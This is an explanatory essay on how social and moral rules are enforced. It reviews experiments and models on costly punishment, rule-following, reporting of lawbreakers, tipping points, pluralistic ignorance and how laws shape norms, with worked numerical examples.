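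People other than students also punish in such games. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) reports experiments with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, and some patterns of punishment appeared in all 15. But critics mentioned in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* object that people in real small-scale societies rarely make sacrifices to punish wrongs done to someone else. Punishing is unusually easy in a laboratory, where the punisher can press a key and remain anonymous. In a village, the offender's relatives may retaliate. Field researchers find that people tend to coordinate before they act, which reduces the sacrifice and makes retaliation harder.

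### Following a rule that nobody enforces

Punishers have less to do if most people follow the rule anyway. In *Why people follow rules* (2025), Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo removed nearly all the usual reasons for obeying a rule. Their experiments had 14,034 participants, most of them recruited online. In the basic task, participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They each started with 20 money units, worth $1 in total, and lost one every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. Participants read that the rule was to wait for green, but also that they would earn most by moving as fast as possible. Ignoring the red light harmed nobody and carried no penalty.

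Even so, 70 percent of participants waited. When the experimenters first quizzed participants on what waiting would cost them, 58 percent waited. The result was similar when a cross above a grey area replaced the traffic light, so habits learned on the road can't be the whole explanation.

Gächter and colleagues asked other participants whether they would wait at the light, depending on how many people followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. About 23 percent would wait regardless. Others would wait only if enough people waited or disapproved of jumping the light. The share willing to wait was 40 percent when hardly anyone disapproved and 60 percent when nearly everyone did. In a second round of the task, 77 percent waited if they saw nobody else's behaviour, but only 55 percent waited after watching six others jump the light. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri,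 Gächter and colleagues, 2025) again found that seeing people break a rule leads others to break it.

A further experiment added ordinary reasons for obeying, one at a time.

| Consequence of jumping the light | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| It cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | 61% |
| It also brings a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% |
| It also brings a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% |

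The donation and the risk of a penalty increased obedience, but more than half of the participants waited without either. Some of them may have wanted to please the experimenter. Gächter and colleagues reply that they meant to study people's willingness to do what a rule requires. The sums were tiny, however, and people who wait 12 seconds for a light might not give up a tenth of their income to follow a rule. The participants also had no reason to think the rule was mistaken.

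### Who does the blaming

Some people shun a wrongdoer out of self-interest, as an employer avoids an unreliable worker. Others join in because they fear what their neighbours will think if they don't. But the first people to punish must be willing to do so at a loss to themselves, and they will mostly be those who share the feeling behind the rule.

In the game with 100 players, suppose each indignant player will spend up to 0.05 on penalising an offender. Twenty of them can impose a penalty of 1, which is enough to make her contribute. Ten can impose only 0.5, which leaves her better off not contributing. But if 80 players don't contribute, the 20 indignant players would have to spend nearly 4 units each to deter them all, which is more than any of them has. So the same 20 people could enforce the rule if most players already followed it, but not if most broke it.

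People also feel more punitive when they think others condemn the act, as the title *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* indicates. Someone who is privately appalled may therefore do little if she thinks nobody else minds.

Punishment also works better when the offender also thinks the act was wrong. Gaus cites experiments with a game in which one player can decide to take some of another's money, and the victim can respond by destroying the money before it changes hands. Players who had thought their taking unfair, but hoped to get away with it, took less after a victim did this. Players who saw nothing unfair in it suffered the same loss but did not accept it as a reproach, and they went on taking as much as before.

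People also react most strongly to wrongs done to themselves. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Gaus reports an experiment by Simon Knight in which people deciding whether to refuse cared more about the offer they had received than about whether the proposer was generally fair. If this holds outside the laboratory, customers will help enforce a rule against cheating them, because being cheated makes them angry. Rules about giving to distant strangers or eating meat protect people and animals that are too far away or unable to complain, so supporters of these rules have to become indignant on their behalf, which probably requires more teaching.

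Harwick thinks written rules could not fully replace this kind of indignation. People who want to cheat will look for a move the rules don't mention, and others may sense that somebody is exploiting them before they can say which rule he broke. But people can also feel exploited when nobody has wronged them, and some of the players who punished generous contributors may have felt that way.

### Punishment can also support bad rules

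Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, found that one way to solve the second-order free-rider problem is to punish both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish when they should. If the penalties are heavy enough, nobody gains by breaking the rule or by ignoring those who do. But this works whether or not the rule does any good, hence the "(or anything else)" in the title.

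Suppose 100 people live under a rule that each must throw half a unit into the sea every year. Anyone who keeps the half unit, or who fails to help punish someone who did, loses a whole unit. Each person does best to obey, even if everyone privately thinks the rule is absurd and all of them would be half a unit better off without it. Since nobody breaks the rule, nobody has to spend anything on punishment.

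*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) reports an experiment with a modified public goods game, in which contributions reduced the group's total earnings as well as the contributor's own. Players contributed more when they could punish one another, which left their groups poorer.

People may not be willing to enforce just any rule. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) compares two explanations of punishment in cooperation games, and the results favour the view that people punish those who let their partners down, whether or not most others do the same. That gives useful rules some advantage over arbitrary ones, but people may still punish a harmless act if they have learned to see it as letting the group down.

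Harwick gives forced marriage, human sacrifice and self-destructive food taboos as examples of harmful practices that people have enforced on one another. He thinks such practices are most likely to survive in societies that face little competition from others, because members find it hard to criticise rules that seem self-evident to them. But in some cases, people have gladly abandoned a harmful practice once they could all switch to a new one together. Until then, families that privately disliked the practice had reason to keep following it and to blame those that did not.

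## What happens when a rule conflicts with majority feeling

People can go on enforcing a practice that most of them privately dislike, so an established rule can survive being unpopular. A new rule is in a weaker position because nobody enforces it yet, and if most people see nothing wrong with the act it forbids, it is unclear who would start. Most research on this problem is about laws. Legislatures sometimes pass laws that many people reject, and arrests and trials leave records, while a moral rule that nobody adopts usually leaves none.

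### Reporting a partner who breaks the law

Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, start from the fact that officials see very little of what people do. They cite a 2014 survey of fraud cases in which tips first exposed 42.2 percent of the frauds, while law enforcement agencies detected only 2.2 percent themselves. A law against fraud therefore depends on colleagues and business partners who are willing to report it.

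In their model, each person has a preferred level of some behaviour that harms others, such as concealing sales from the tax office. She chooses how much to conceal and then meets a partner at random. Leaving out some details, her payoff is

payoff = −a × (own behaviour − preferred level)² − (1 − a) × (own behaviour − partner's behaviour)² − harm from others − any fine

The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about her own preference compared with fitting in with her partner. Fitting in matters because two firms that conceal the same share of a deal can keep books that match, while a firm that declares everything makes trouble for a partner that doesn't.

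The law sets a maximum level for a behaviour, and officials have a small probability of detecting a breach. If they miss it, the offender's partner can report it, and the offender then pays a fine and must reduce her behaviour to the legal maximum. A partner who is also breaking the law cannot report anyone, since investigators would look at her books too. Law-abiding partners always want to report, because this brings the offender's behaviour closer to their own and reduces the harm they suffer.

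### Why one law can have several outcomes

Suppose officials detect 5 percent of breaches and the fine is 10. If a share x of people break the law, an offender's expected fine is

10 × [0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − x)]

| Share who break the law | Chance of paying the fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5% | 9.05 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 5.25 |
| 90% | 14.5% | 1.45 |

The law, the fine and the number of police are the same in every row. Suppose that breaking the law is worth 5 to each person. If 10 percent break it, they would do better to stop. If 90 percent break it, the remaining 10 percent would do better to join them. There are therefore two equilibria, one where everyone obeys and one where nobody does. The tipping point between them is about 47 percent obeying. Above that share, the rest do better to obey too.

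A stricter law can raise the tipping point. If the legislature lowers the maximum, obeying becomes more of a sacrifice. Breaking the law might now be worth 7, which raises the tipping point to about 68 percent. A town where 60 percent of people obey would drift towards full obedience under the old law but away from it under the new one. Acemoglu and Jackson find that the effect reverses when one partner's misconduct does the other a lot of direct harm. More people then obey a stricter law, because they want to remain able to report a partner. A worker whose employer ignores safety rules has this kind of reason to follow the rules himself.

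People in the full model differ in how much they want to break the law, so the bad equilibrium usually has some people obeying and others not. A large enough fine removes the bad equilibrium and leaves full obedience as the only one. If the fine rises only slightly, fewer people break the law, but those who still do are the ones who most want to. They break it by more than before because they choose their behaviour to suit partners like themselves.

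### Abrupt and gradual tightening

Acemoglu and Jackson also study what happens over time, when each new generation deals with the one before it. This example simplifies theirs, uses invented numbers, and assumes people care only about fitting in. Traders conceal 40 percent of their sales, and the government wants them to conceal no more than 10 percent. New traders deal with older ones, who may keep to the limit that applied when they started. A trader whose rate of concealment is d percentage points away from their partner's loses d²/100. Officials again detect 5 percent of breaches and charge a fine of 10.

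If the government imposes the 10 percent limit at once, a newcomer who obeys is 30 points away from her older partner, which lowers her payoff by 9. If she ignores the limit, her partner will not report her, because that would force her down to 10 percent and the two would no longer match. She risks only official detection, with an expected loss of about 1. All the newcomers therefore ignore the law. When they become the older traders, they cannot report anyone, because they are offenders too.

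Suppose the government lowers the limit to 35 percent instead. A newcomer now loses 0.25 by obeying, but her expected loss from ignoring the limit is about 0.5 even if nobody reports her, so she obeys. The next generation deals with partners who conceal 35 percent, so a newcomer again loses only 0.25 by obeying a limit of 30 percent. Six steps bring the limit down to 10 percent, with everyone obeying at each step. By then, an older trader would gladly report a newcomer who concealed 40 percent. Steps of up to about 7 percentage points would also work.

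Gradual tightening succeeds here because people have to change so little at each step that even weak policing can enforce it. Acemoglu and Jackson prove the contrast between gradual and sudden change only for cases in which official detection is unlikely and people care mainly about fitting in. They also point out that their model leaves out politics, and that a radical change may work by breaking the power of those who benefit from the existing order. A drawback of gradual tightening is that six generations of traders would go on cheating the public while the limit came down, and every government in that period would have to keep to the plan.

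### How one strict law can weaken another

A law that turns many people into offenders can protect those who break a different law, because offenders cannot safely report others. Suppose 10 percent of people in a town dump waste illegally, so that a dumper's expected fine is 9.05. The town then bans a drug that 60 percent of people use, including all the dumpers. Only 40 percent can now safely call the police, and the expected fine for dumping falls to 4.3. Someone for whom dumping is worth 6 will now start doing it.

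In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a moderate second law can have the opposite effect, because people who obey both laws gain the right to report breaches of either. Acemoglu and Jackson use this result to question the "broken windows" theory of policing, which blames serious crime in poor districts on tolerance of petty offences. They agree that petty law-breaking can spread once it is common, but they mainly blame laws that turn much of the population into offenders. They therefore think legalising the milder conduct would do more good than policing it harder.

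They also suggest an amnesty for people who report while breaking the law themselves. This would greatly increase reporting, since offenders otherwise stay silent.

### Duelling and Prohibition

An earlier version of Acemoglu and Jackson's *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2014) begins with duelling. Louis XIII of France outlawed it in 1626, and he and Louis XIV tried to enforce the ban, even executing officers who took part. Yet the historian John Lynn reported some 10,000 duels among French officers during the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, with more than 4,000 deaths. These figures may be far from exact because illegal duels are hard to count, but the ban clearly did not end duelling.

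The case fits the model in one respect. The authorities saw few duels and relied on reports from participants and witnesses, most of whom shared the duellists' code. Duellists also chose one another as opponents. In the numerical example, when 10 percent break the law, the expected fine falls from 9.05 to about 4.8 if offenders can arrange to deal with fellow offenders half the time. But the history is also consistent with Posner and Rasmusen's suggestion that a legal penalty made a duel better proof of honour. Duels might then have continued even if witnesses had been more willing to talk.

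Nobles and officers were also a small part of the French population. The majority's feelings about duelling hardly mattered, because most people neither fought nor witnessed duels. A rule about how bankers should treat their clients may similarly depend more on bankers' feelings than on the majority's.

American Prohibition is the most frequently cited case, but it is less clear than its reputation suggests. From 1920 to 1933, the law banned making, selling and transporting alcohol, but not drinking it. In the best-known estimates, from 1991, the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel inferred consumption from cirrhosis deaths, drunkenness arrests and similar records. They estimated that drinking first fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60 to 70 percent within several years. It changed little immediately after repeal.

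Prohibition reduced drinking considerably, especially at the start. Drinking later recovered, as one would expect if fewer people were willing to report offenders as offenders became more common, but smugglers and illegal distillers also needed time to build up their trade. Drinking did not jump after repeal, which suggests that the ban had little effect by then, although the Depression may also have kept people from buying more.

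Enforcement of Prohibition was weak from the beginning. The federal government started with roughly 1,500 agents for the whole country and expected the states to help, but Maryland never passed an enforcement law and New York repealed its own in 1923. Whether Prohibition conflicted with majority feeling when it began is less clear, because nobody ran representative opinion polls in 1920 and 46 of the 48 states ratified the amendment. Some people may have supported the ban in principle and changed their minds when they saw how it worked.

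Robinson and Holcomb (2022), in *The Criminogenic Effects of Damaging Criminal Law's Moral Credibility*, also claim that contempt for Prohibition led people to break laws unrelated to alcohol. That is possible, but crime could rise without anyone losing respect for the law in general, because a large illegal trade gives gangs something to fight over and officials a reason to take bribes.

### Officials who soften the law

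In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a law fails because citizens stop reporting violations. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argued in *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000) that a law can also fail because officials stop applying it. Police, prosecutors, jurors and judges feel some duty to enforce the law, but they also have their own views about what offenders deserve. If the penalty is slightly harsher than they think right, they usually enforce the law anyway. If it is much harsher, police overlook the offence, prosecutors drop charges, juries acquit, and judges pass the lightest sentence they can.

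A harsher law can therefore produce less punishment. Suppose juries convict 80 percent of guilty defendants when the penalty is one year in prison, but only 10 percent when it is five years. The average sentence for a guilty defendant falls from 0.8 years to 0.5. Kahan added that when people see offenders go free, they conclude that the conduct cannot be very bad, which strengthens the feeling that made the officials reluctant.

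Kahan's solution was to keep the law only a little ahead of opinion. Officials would then enforce it, the public would come to take the offence more seriously, and legislators could raise the penalty again. Acemoglu and Jackson give similar advice for a different reason, so a successful gradual reform would not show which of them was right. Knowing who had been failing to cooperate before the reform would help. A speed camera that sends out fines automatically doesn't depend on witnesses or police being willing to act, so under both theories it should avoid the problem, at least until voters turned against the cameras.

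Drunk driving may be a counterexample. Works in Progress' *How the war on drunk driving was won* credits tough enforcement with changing what drivers thought acceptable. Tens of thousands of people faced criminal sanctions, and many went to jail. Governments ran hard-hitting education campaigns at the same time, so the penalties may not account for all of the change. Public opinion may also have already been close enough to the law for officials to enforce it.

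Parents, teachers and friends have even more discretion in enforcing moral rules than juries have in applying the law. A father who thinks a rule about honesty is too strict can let his daughter's small lies pass, and no court will review his decision.

### Do unjust sentences reduce respect for the law?

*The Disutility of Injustice* (Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig, 2010) tested whether people become less willing to obey the law and help its officials once they learn that it departs from their sense of justice. Robinson argues more broadly that criminal law should follow the community's shared intuitions about who deserves punishment and how much, because people defer to a law they regard as a reliable moral guide.

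Study 2a had 59 participants, recruited through contacts at the University of Pennsylvania Law School and an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants first rated their agreement with statements about the law on a scale from 1 to 9. They then read seven real cases and chose a sentence for each before seeing what the court had done. In one, a man with two small previous frauds took $120.75 to repair a bar's air conditioner and never came back. Participants gave him 4.4 years on average, while the court gave him life without parole. In another, a man who had raped eleven women escaped punishment because his father was a diplomat. Participants would have given him 33.9 years. Five of the seven outcomes were much harsher than participants thought right, and two were much more lenient.

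Finally, participants rated the statements again, imagining that they lived under a legal system that had decided all seven cases. People who answer the same questions twice may guess that the researchers expect a change, so in Study 2b, 207 participants answered only once. Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned 108 of them to the same seven cases and the other 99 to cases with sentences close to what most people think fair.

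| Statement (average agreement, 1 to 9) | 2a: before | 2a: after | 2b: fairer cases | 2b: unjust cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person serving life must have done something heinous | 6.46 | 5.14 | 6.59 | 5.35 |
| False comments online must be condemnable if they are a crime | 6.14 | 5.76 | 5.38 | 5.59 |
| A tax manoeuvre with a long sentence must be condemnable | 5.25 | 4.63 | 5.16 | 4.34 |
| I would report someone for taking an arrowhead from a historic site | 5.93 | 5.14 | 5.65 | 4.95 |
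| I would take a gun I found to the police | 6.66 | 5.56 | 5.40 | 4.32 |
| I might report a neighbour who keeps too many dogs | 5.15 | 4.59 | 4.75 | 4.43 |
| I would go back to a petrol station I forgot to pay | 7.05 | 5.69 | 6.63 | 5.63 |
| I would go back to a restaurant I forgot to pay | 7.15 | 5.71 | 6.47 | 5.84 |

In Study 2a, agreement fell for all eight statements, though the fall for online comments could be due to chance. In Study 2b, six of the eight differences were statistically significant, and these six ranged from about 0.6 to 1.2 points. The study reports averages and significance levels but not the spread of the answers, so we can't convert the differences into standard effect sizes. The differences look moderate on a nine-point scale, considering that participants had read only seven short cases.

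Several features weaken the result. Study 2a included four other questions on similar issues that showed no change, and Robinson and colleagues mention them only in a footnote. Both studies measured what people said they would do in an imaginary country. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the questions about going back to pay are ambiguous. An honest customer who drove off without paying might stay away out of fear if the system gives a man life in prison for a small fraud. Robinson and colleagues also expect the law's reputation to matter mostly in borderline cases, since people know that murder is wrong whatever they think of the courts.

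Study 3 looked for the same connection outside an experiment, using a telephone survey from 2000 of 1,567 American adults. The analysis covered the 141 usable answers from people who had recently served as a juror or witness in a criminal case, or whose household included someone who had. Respondents rated how well local courts handled cases involving violence, drugs or drink, and juveniles, and said how likely they were to go to court over a similar dispute in future. The correlation between the ratings and this likelihood was 0.283, and the standardised coefficient was 0.265 after controlling for sex, age, race, education, income and marital status.

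A correlation of 0.283 accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in people's answers. Robinson and colleagues say that the survey cannot establish cause and effect, and that they could not rule out bias from their choice of respondents. The measures also match the theory only loosely. Someone may rate a court highly because it is quick or polite, and willingness to use the courts is not the same as willingness to obey the law. When Robinson and colleagues added a measure of how fair people thought court procedures were, it too predicted willingness to return, but they do not report how much of the original effect remained.

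Other experiments have tested whether the damage spreads. In *Flouting the Law*, Nadler found that people who read about laws they saw as unjust became more willing to break unrelated ones, such as traffic and copyright rules. A later experiment by Mullen and Nadler, described by Robinson and colleagues, measured behaviour instead of intentions. In it, 137 students read about the trial of a doctor accused of performing an unlawful late abortion, then returned their materials. Invisible numbers on the pens showed who had kept one. Students with strong pro-choice views were substantially more likely to keep the pen if they had read that the jury convicted the doctor. Keeping the pen was a real offence unrelated to abortion, though a very small one.

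### The critics and the reply

Julian Roberts and Jan de Keijser object that the experiments measure only attitudes and intentions. Robinson and Holcomb reply that no government would let psychologists make its courts less just in order to see whether crime rose, and turn to history instead. Besides Prohibition, their cases include resistance to the Vietnam draft, mask rules during the 1918 influenza epidemic, and the black market in Berlin after the Second World War. In each, they say, people lost faith in the law and then obeyed it less.

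These cases show that people often break laws they think unjust. They are much weaker evidence that disrespect spreads to other laws, because much else was changing at the same time. American crime rose during the Vietnam War, for example, but it also rose in those years in European countries that drafted nobody to fight there.

John Rappaport argues that most of the earlier research concerns compliance with the unpopular law itself. He adds that Robinson's own experiments found only slight effects from massively unjust sentences, so ordinary, milder injustices might have almost none. Kenneth Simons similarly suggests that a legal system may keep its authority if it roughly matches people's values. Robinson and Holcomb answer that every small loss of credibility produces a small loss of compliance. They also say that shocking sentences are not rare, because common rules such as mandatory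 life terms for repeat offenders produce them.

They are right that the experiments included unrelated offences, but their claim about small losses goes beyond the data. The follow-up experiment, Study 2b, randomly assigned people to two groups, not to the three levels of disillusionment they describe. The third set of answers came from participants in Study 2a before they had read anything. Most answers from the group that read the fairer cases did not differ detectably from that baseline. A smooth decline would produce this pattern in a small sample, but so would the kind of threshold Simons describes.

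A study by Christopher Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein suggested that departing from the community's views has no significant or lasting effect on willingness to obey the law. Robinson and two colleagues have disputed its methods and say that its results support their own position. Adam Kolber argues that even if injustice reduces compliance, legislators would need to know by how much before giving up a severe penalty that deters crime. Robinson and Holcomb call this an important point but reply that other principles for setting punishments have worse problems. That may justify their choice of principle, but legislators would still not know how much injustice reduces compliance.

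Learning of gross injustices makes people say they would defer to the legal system somewhat less, and at least one experiment found a small effect on honesty. Nobody has shown how long such effects last or whether they noticeably raise crime.

### Four routes to failure in a moral code

A moral rule that conflicts with majority feeling could fail because it takes a lot of effort to teach, people feel no guilt when they break it, bystanders do not blame those who do, or it weakens the authority of other rules. A rule may fail for several of these reasons at once, but the evidence for each is different.

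Almost no evidence supports the assumption, made in the extension of Kaplow and Shavell's model, that a rule far from what people already feel is harder to teach. Nobody has measured how much harder it is to instil guilt about an act that most adults think harmless. Research on law does not help, because a legislature can pass an unpopular law without teaching anyone to feel anything.

There is more evidence that people readily break rules they don't feel guilty about breaking. Robinson and colleagues describe a survey by Herbert Jacob of 176 people in Evanston, Illinois. Among those who thought the 55-mile speed limit was right, 62.3 percent kept to it, compared with 9.8 percent of those who thought it was wrong. For the ban on marijuana, the figures were 85 and 36 percent. Tom Tyler's work on why people obey the law also supports this. As Robinson and Holcomb report his figures, morality,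 meaning whether people think the offences are wrong, had a weight of 0.33 in explaining compliance, compared with 0.11 for the legitimacy of the authorities and 0.02 for deterrence.

These surveys are about laws, but they measure moral feeling, so their results apply fairly directly to moral codes. They do not establish causation, since someone who likes driving fast has a reason to decide that the speed limit is silly. The traffic-light experiments also showed that guilt about a particular act is not always necessary for people to follow a rule, though the people in them had no reason to object to the rule. Better measurements would help, but Hemel (2025) observes in *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame* that economists who study law have paid little attention to guilt when asking how many rules a society should have or how strictly to enforce them.

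Laboratory experiments also give some direct evidence that bystanders feel more punitive when they think others condemn an act. Applying Acemoglu and Jackson's model to moral codes, with blame in place of reporting, remains an analogy. A man who lights bonfires can still complain about his neighbour's smoke without risking a fine, though he may look like a hypocrite. Widespread breaches may therefore silence fewer people under a moral code than the model implies.

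The advice to tighten gradually is harder to apply to a moral code. In the example of the traders, newcomers accepted each small step because officials might catch them, and a moral code has no officials. Guilt could replace the threat of being caught. If each step lowers a newcomer's payoff by 0.25, guilt that slightly outweighs that loss would be enough. But she would have to feel guilty about exceeding a limit that her parents' generation did not have, and conscience changes more slowly than law. Small steps are still more promising than large ones because they require less guilt.

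Singer found in Sidgwick and Urmson the worry that, when a moral code is very demanding, one unpopular rule could weaken others. The experiments on unjust sentences come nearest to testing this, but they are about law. The missing pens are the closest evidence about morality, because keeping a pen is mainly a breach of ordinary honesty, but the students were reacting to a verdict, not a moral demand.

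A foolish law gives people a reason to doubt other laws, because the same state makes and enforces them all. But most people learn moral rules from many sources. Someone who rejects an activist's argument against eating meat has no particular reason to doubt the rule against stealing, which she learned from her parents. Doubt about one moral rule should spread more easily to others where one authority teaches the whole code. If a church presents its rules about contraception and honesty as equally the will of God, members who stop believing in the rules about contraception may begin to doubt those about honesty.

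## How rules the majority first rejected have taken hold

When the US Supreme Court struck down state laws against marriage between Black and white people in 1967, most Americans disapproved of such marriages, but few do now. So a rule that most people first reject can still take hold. Some rules spread because people were only waiting for others to go first, or were wrong about what others thought. In other cases a law may have changed people's minds, or a small group may have kept a strict rule among its own members.

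### How one person can tip a group

The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed the simplest model of how behaviour spreads. *Modelling social norms* explains that each person in the model has a threshold, the share of others who must already be doing something before she will do it too.

Suppose ten colleagues eat lunch together, and one of them decides to stop eating meat whatever the others do. A second will stop once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who will stop only after the other nine. After the first person stops, the others follow one by one until all ten have stopped. But if the second person needs two colleagues to go first instead of one, the other nine go on eating meat.

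A survey of attitudes would hardly distinguish these two groups, since the average threshold is 4.5 people in one and 4.6 in the other. In the second group, an activist could get everyone to stop eating meat by persuading just one more person, even the most reluctant of the ten, to stop unconditionally. Two people would then have stopped, and all the others would follow. But the example assumes that everybody has a threshold. Someone who would eat meat even if all nine colleagues had given it up does not have one, so the rule can't spread to her by example.

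The model is hard to test against history because nobody can go back and change the number of activists. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) varied that number in an experiment with 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in confederates who always used a different name.

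In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up between 25 and 31 percent, at least 72 percent of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, the new name took hold only in the group that had one more confederate.

A quarter of the group can be enough to spread a new name because people judge by recent experience. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the results, participants remember roughly their last 12 partners and choose the name that would have earned them the most with those partners. If 25 percent of the group use the new name, about one participant in 70 will by chance have heard it from most of her last 12 partners. She switches, which makes others more likely to switch too. If 15 percent use it, only about one in 1,500 will have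 heard it that often, and she will probably switch back.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25 percent is not a universal figure. Earlier estimates of the minority needed to change a convention ranged from 10 to 40 percent. Their simulations suggest that a bias towards the old convention would raise the figure only slightly. But nobody in the experiment had any reason to prefer one name to another, and a participant who switched lost nothing once her partners had switched too. A rule that asks people to give away half their income is different, because they would still be poorer if everyone else followed it.

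### When everyone wants a change and nobody makes it

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020), participants did care which option won. The 1,020 students formed 54 groups, most with 20 members, and chose between blue and green in every round. At first, everyone earned more from blue. Over time, a growing number earned more from green, until everyone did, and the students knew this was happening. But two partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger for whoever chose the less popular colour. The first people to switch therefore lost the most.

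Let b be the extra amount a person earns from green, p the largest possible penalty, and q the share of the group already choosing green. If the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour, someone who chooses green expects to lose p(1 − q)², and someone who chooses blue expects to lose pq². Green pays better when b is greater than the difference between these, which is p(1 − 2q). The tipping point is therefore

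q = 0.5 − 0.5 × b / p

With b = 3 and p = 10, for example, the tipping point is 35 percent. Some people will switch earlier because they hope to speed up the change. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that enough people would do this to tip a group whose tipping point was below 35 percent, but not one whose tipping point was much higher.

| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that changed, out of 6 |
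|---|---|---|
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller group | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for those who led the change | 43% | 3 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 43% | 1 |

The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they made it too large for the group to change, and they raised it over time. People who had just lost money through a mismatch were especially likely to raise it. This is another way people can end up punishing one another in support of a bad rule.

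The poll worked well because it changed everyone's expectations at once. Faster news seems to have discouraged people from switching first, since they found out sooner that nobody was following them. Most people who switched first would have earned more if the whole group had stayed with blue, even where the change succeeded.

By the end of the experiment, however, every participant preferred green. The results suggest what might free a group from a rule that none of its members want, but the reformers never had to win over an opponent. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) models a population whose members differ in how much they care about others. The same campaign can tip the population into the new behaviour, do very little or cause a backlash, depending on people's preferences and on how much the behaviour costs them.

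### When people misjudge the majority

Outside a laboratory, people often do not know what others prefer. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold one opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite, so they act against their own view. If they expect disapproval, they keep quiet, and their silence leaves everyone else with the same false belief.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found this among married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. They anonymously surveyed 500 men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area, and 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men could earn money by guessing how many others in their session had agreed. About three quarters guessed too low, although the average participant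 knew 15 of the other 29.

The researchers then told half the men, chosen at random, the true figure for their session. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service for women. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. The whole effect came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

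Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again. About 16 percent of those who had heard the figure said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of those who had not. About 6 percent of those who had heard it said their wives had been to an interview, compared with 1 percent of the others. The researchers detected no increase in the number of wives with jobs, but the study was too small to rule one out.

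These later results depend on husbands' reports, but a separate experiment used a company's own records. A Saudi survey firm offered about 300 women a day's work, telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. It told some of them that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. The share who chose the malls rose from 18 to 33 percent, and the share who turned up to work there rose from 15 to 26 percent.

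Bursztyn and colleagues also checked whether the men had claimed to be in favour only because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. They gave people in the national survey a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Half the lists included the statement about women's work, and the difference between the average counts implied that 80 percent agreed with it, close to the 82 percent who said so directly. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that male and female students in Riyadh also underestimated support for women's employment. Their perceptions followed a clearly different pattern on questions about its effects on the family, so the mistake may not extend to every related opinion.

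The Saudi findings are strong evidence that a practice can change quickly once people learn what others think, but much weaker evidence that a society can adopt a rule most people oppose. The men's behaviour was far from what most of them believed, and the reform brought it closer. If the survey had found that 13 percent of the men supported women working, rather than 87 percent, announcing the result would probably have made those supporters more cautious.

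### When the law moves first

A law that most people oppose when it passes may later change their minds. This is hard to test because opinion also shapes law. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021) avoids the problem by studying laws with a precise numerical threshold, such as a minimum age for buying alcohol. Selling beer to someone a month short of 18 does no noticeably greater harm than selling it to someone a month past 18. If people judge the two sales very differently, the law is the likely reason.

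They asked 1,248 people in Britain to rate the conduct in short stories from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Different people read versions in which the conduct was just inside or just outside the law. Most participants could win money by choosing the answer that others gave most often, so their ratings reflect what they took to be the common view. The table gives the smallest and largest falls in the average rating across the samples.

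| Conduct | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling alcohol to a young customer | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Bringing undeclared cash into the country | €100 under the limit | €100 over | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Driving after drinking | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Driving on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

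A story about the age of consent produced about as large a fall as those in the first two rows. In further experiments, arbitrary thresholds with no legal force had no such effect, and participants in China responded to legal limits much as British participants did. Goerges, Lane and colleagues later confirmed in a study of about 4,000 people that laws influence norms.

Lane and colleagues explain the jump by arguing that someone who breaks the law shows he is willing to risk a conviction, so others think him less honest and less trustworthy. The effect may be weaker for driving because drivers can exceed a limit by accident and the police miss many small breaches.

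This experiment is good evidence that law can shape moral judgment, but it concerns cases near the legal age limit. Most people in Britain presumably accept that there should be some minimum age for buying alcohol, and the law settles what that age is. The experiment doesn't show whether a law would persuade people who saw nothing wrong with selling alcohol to children.

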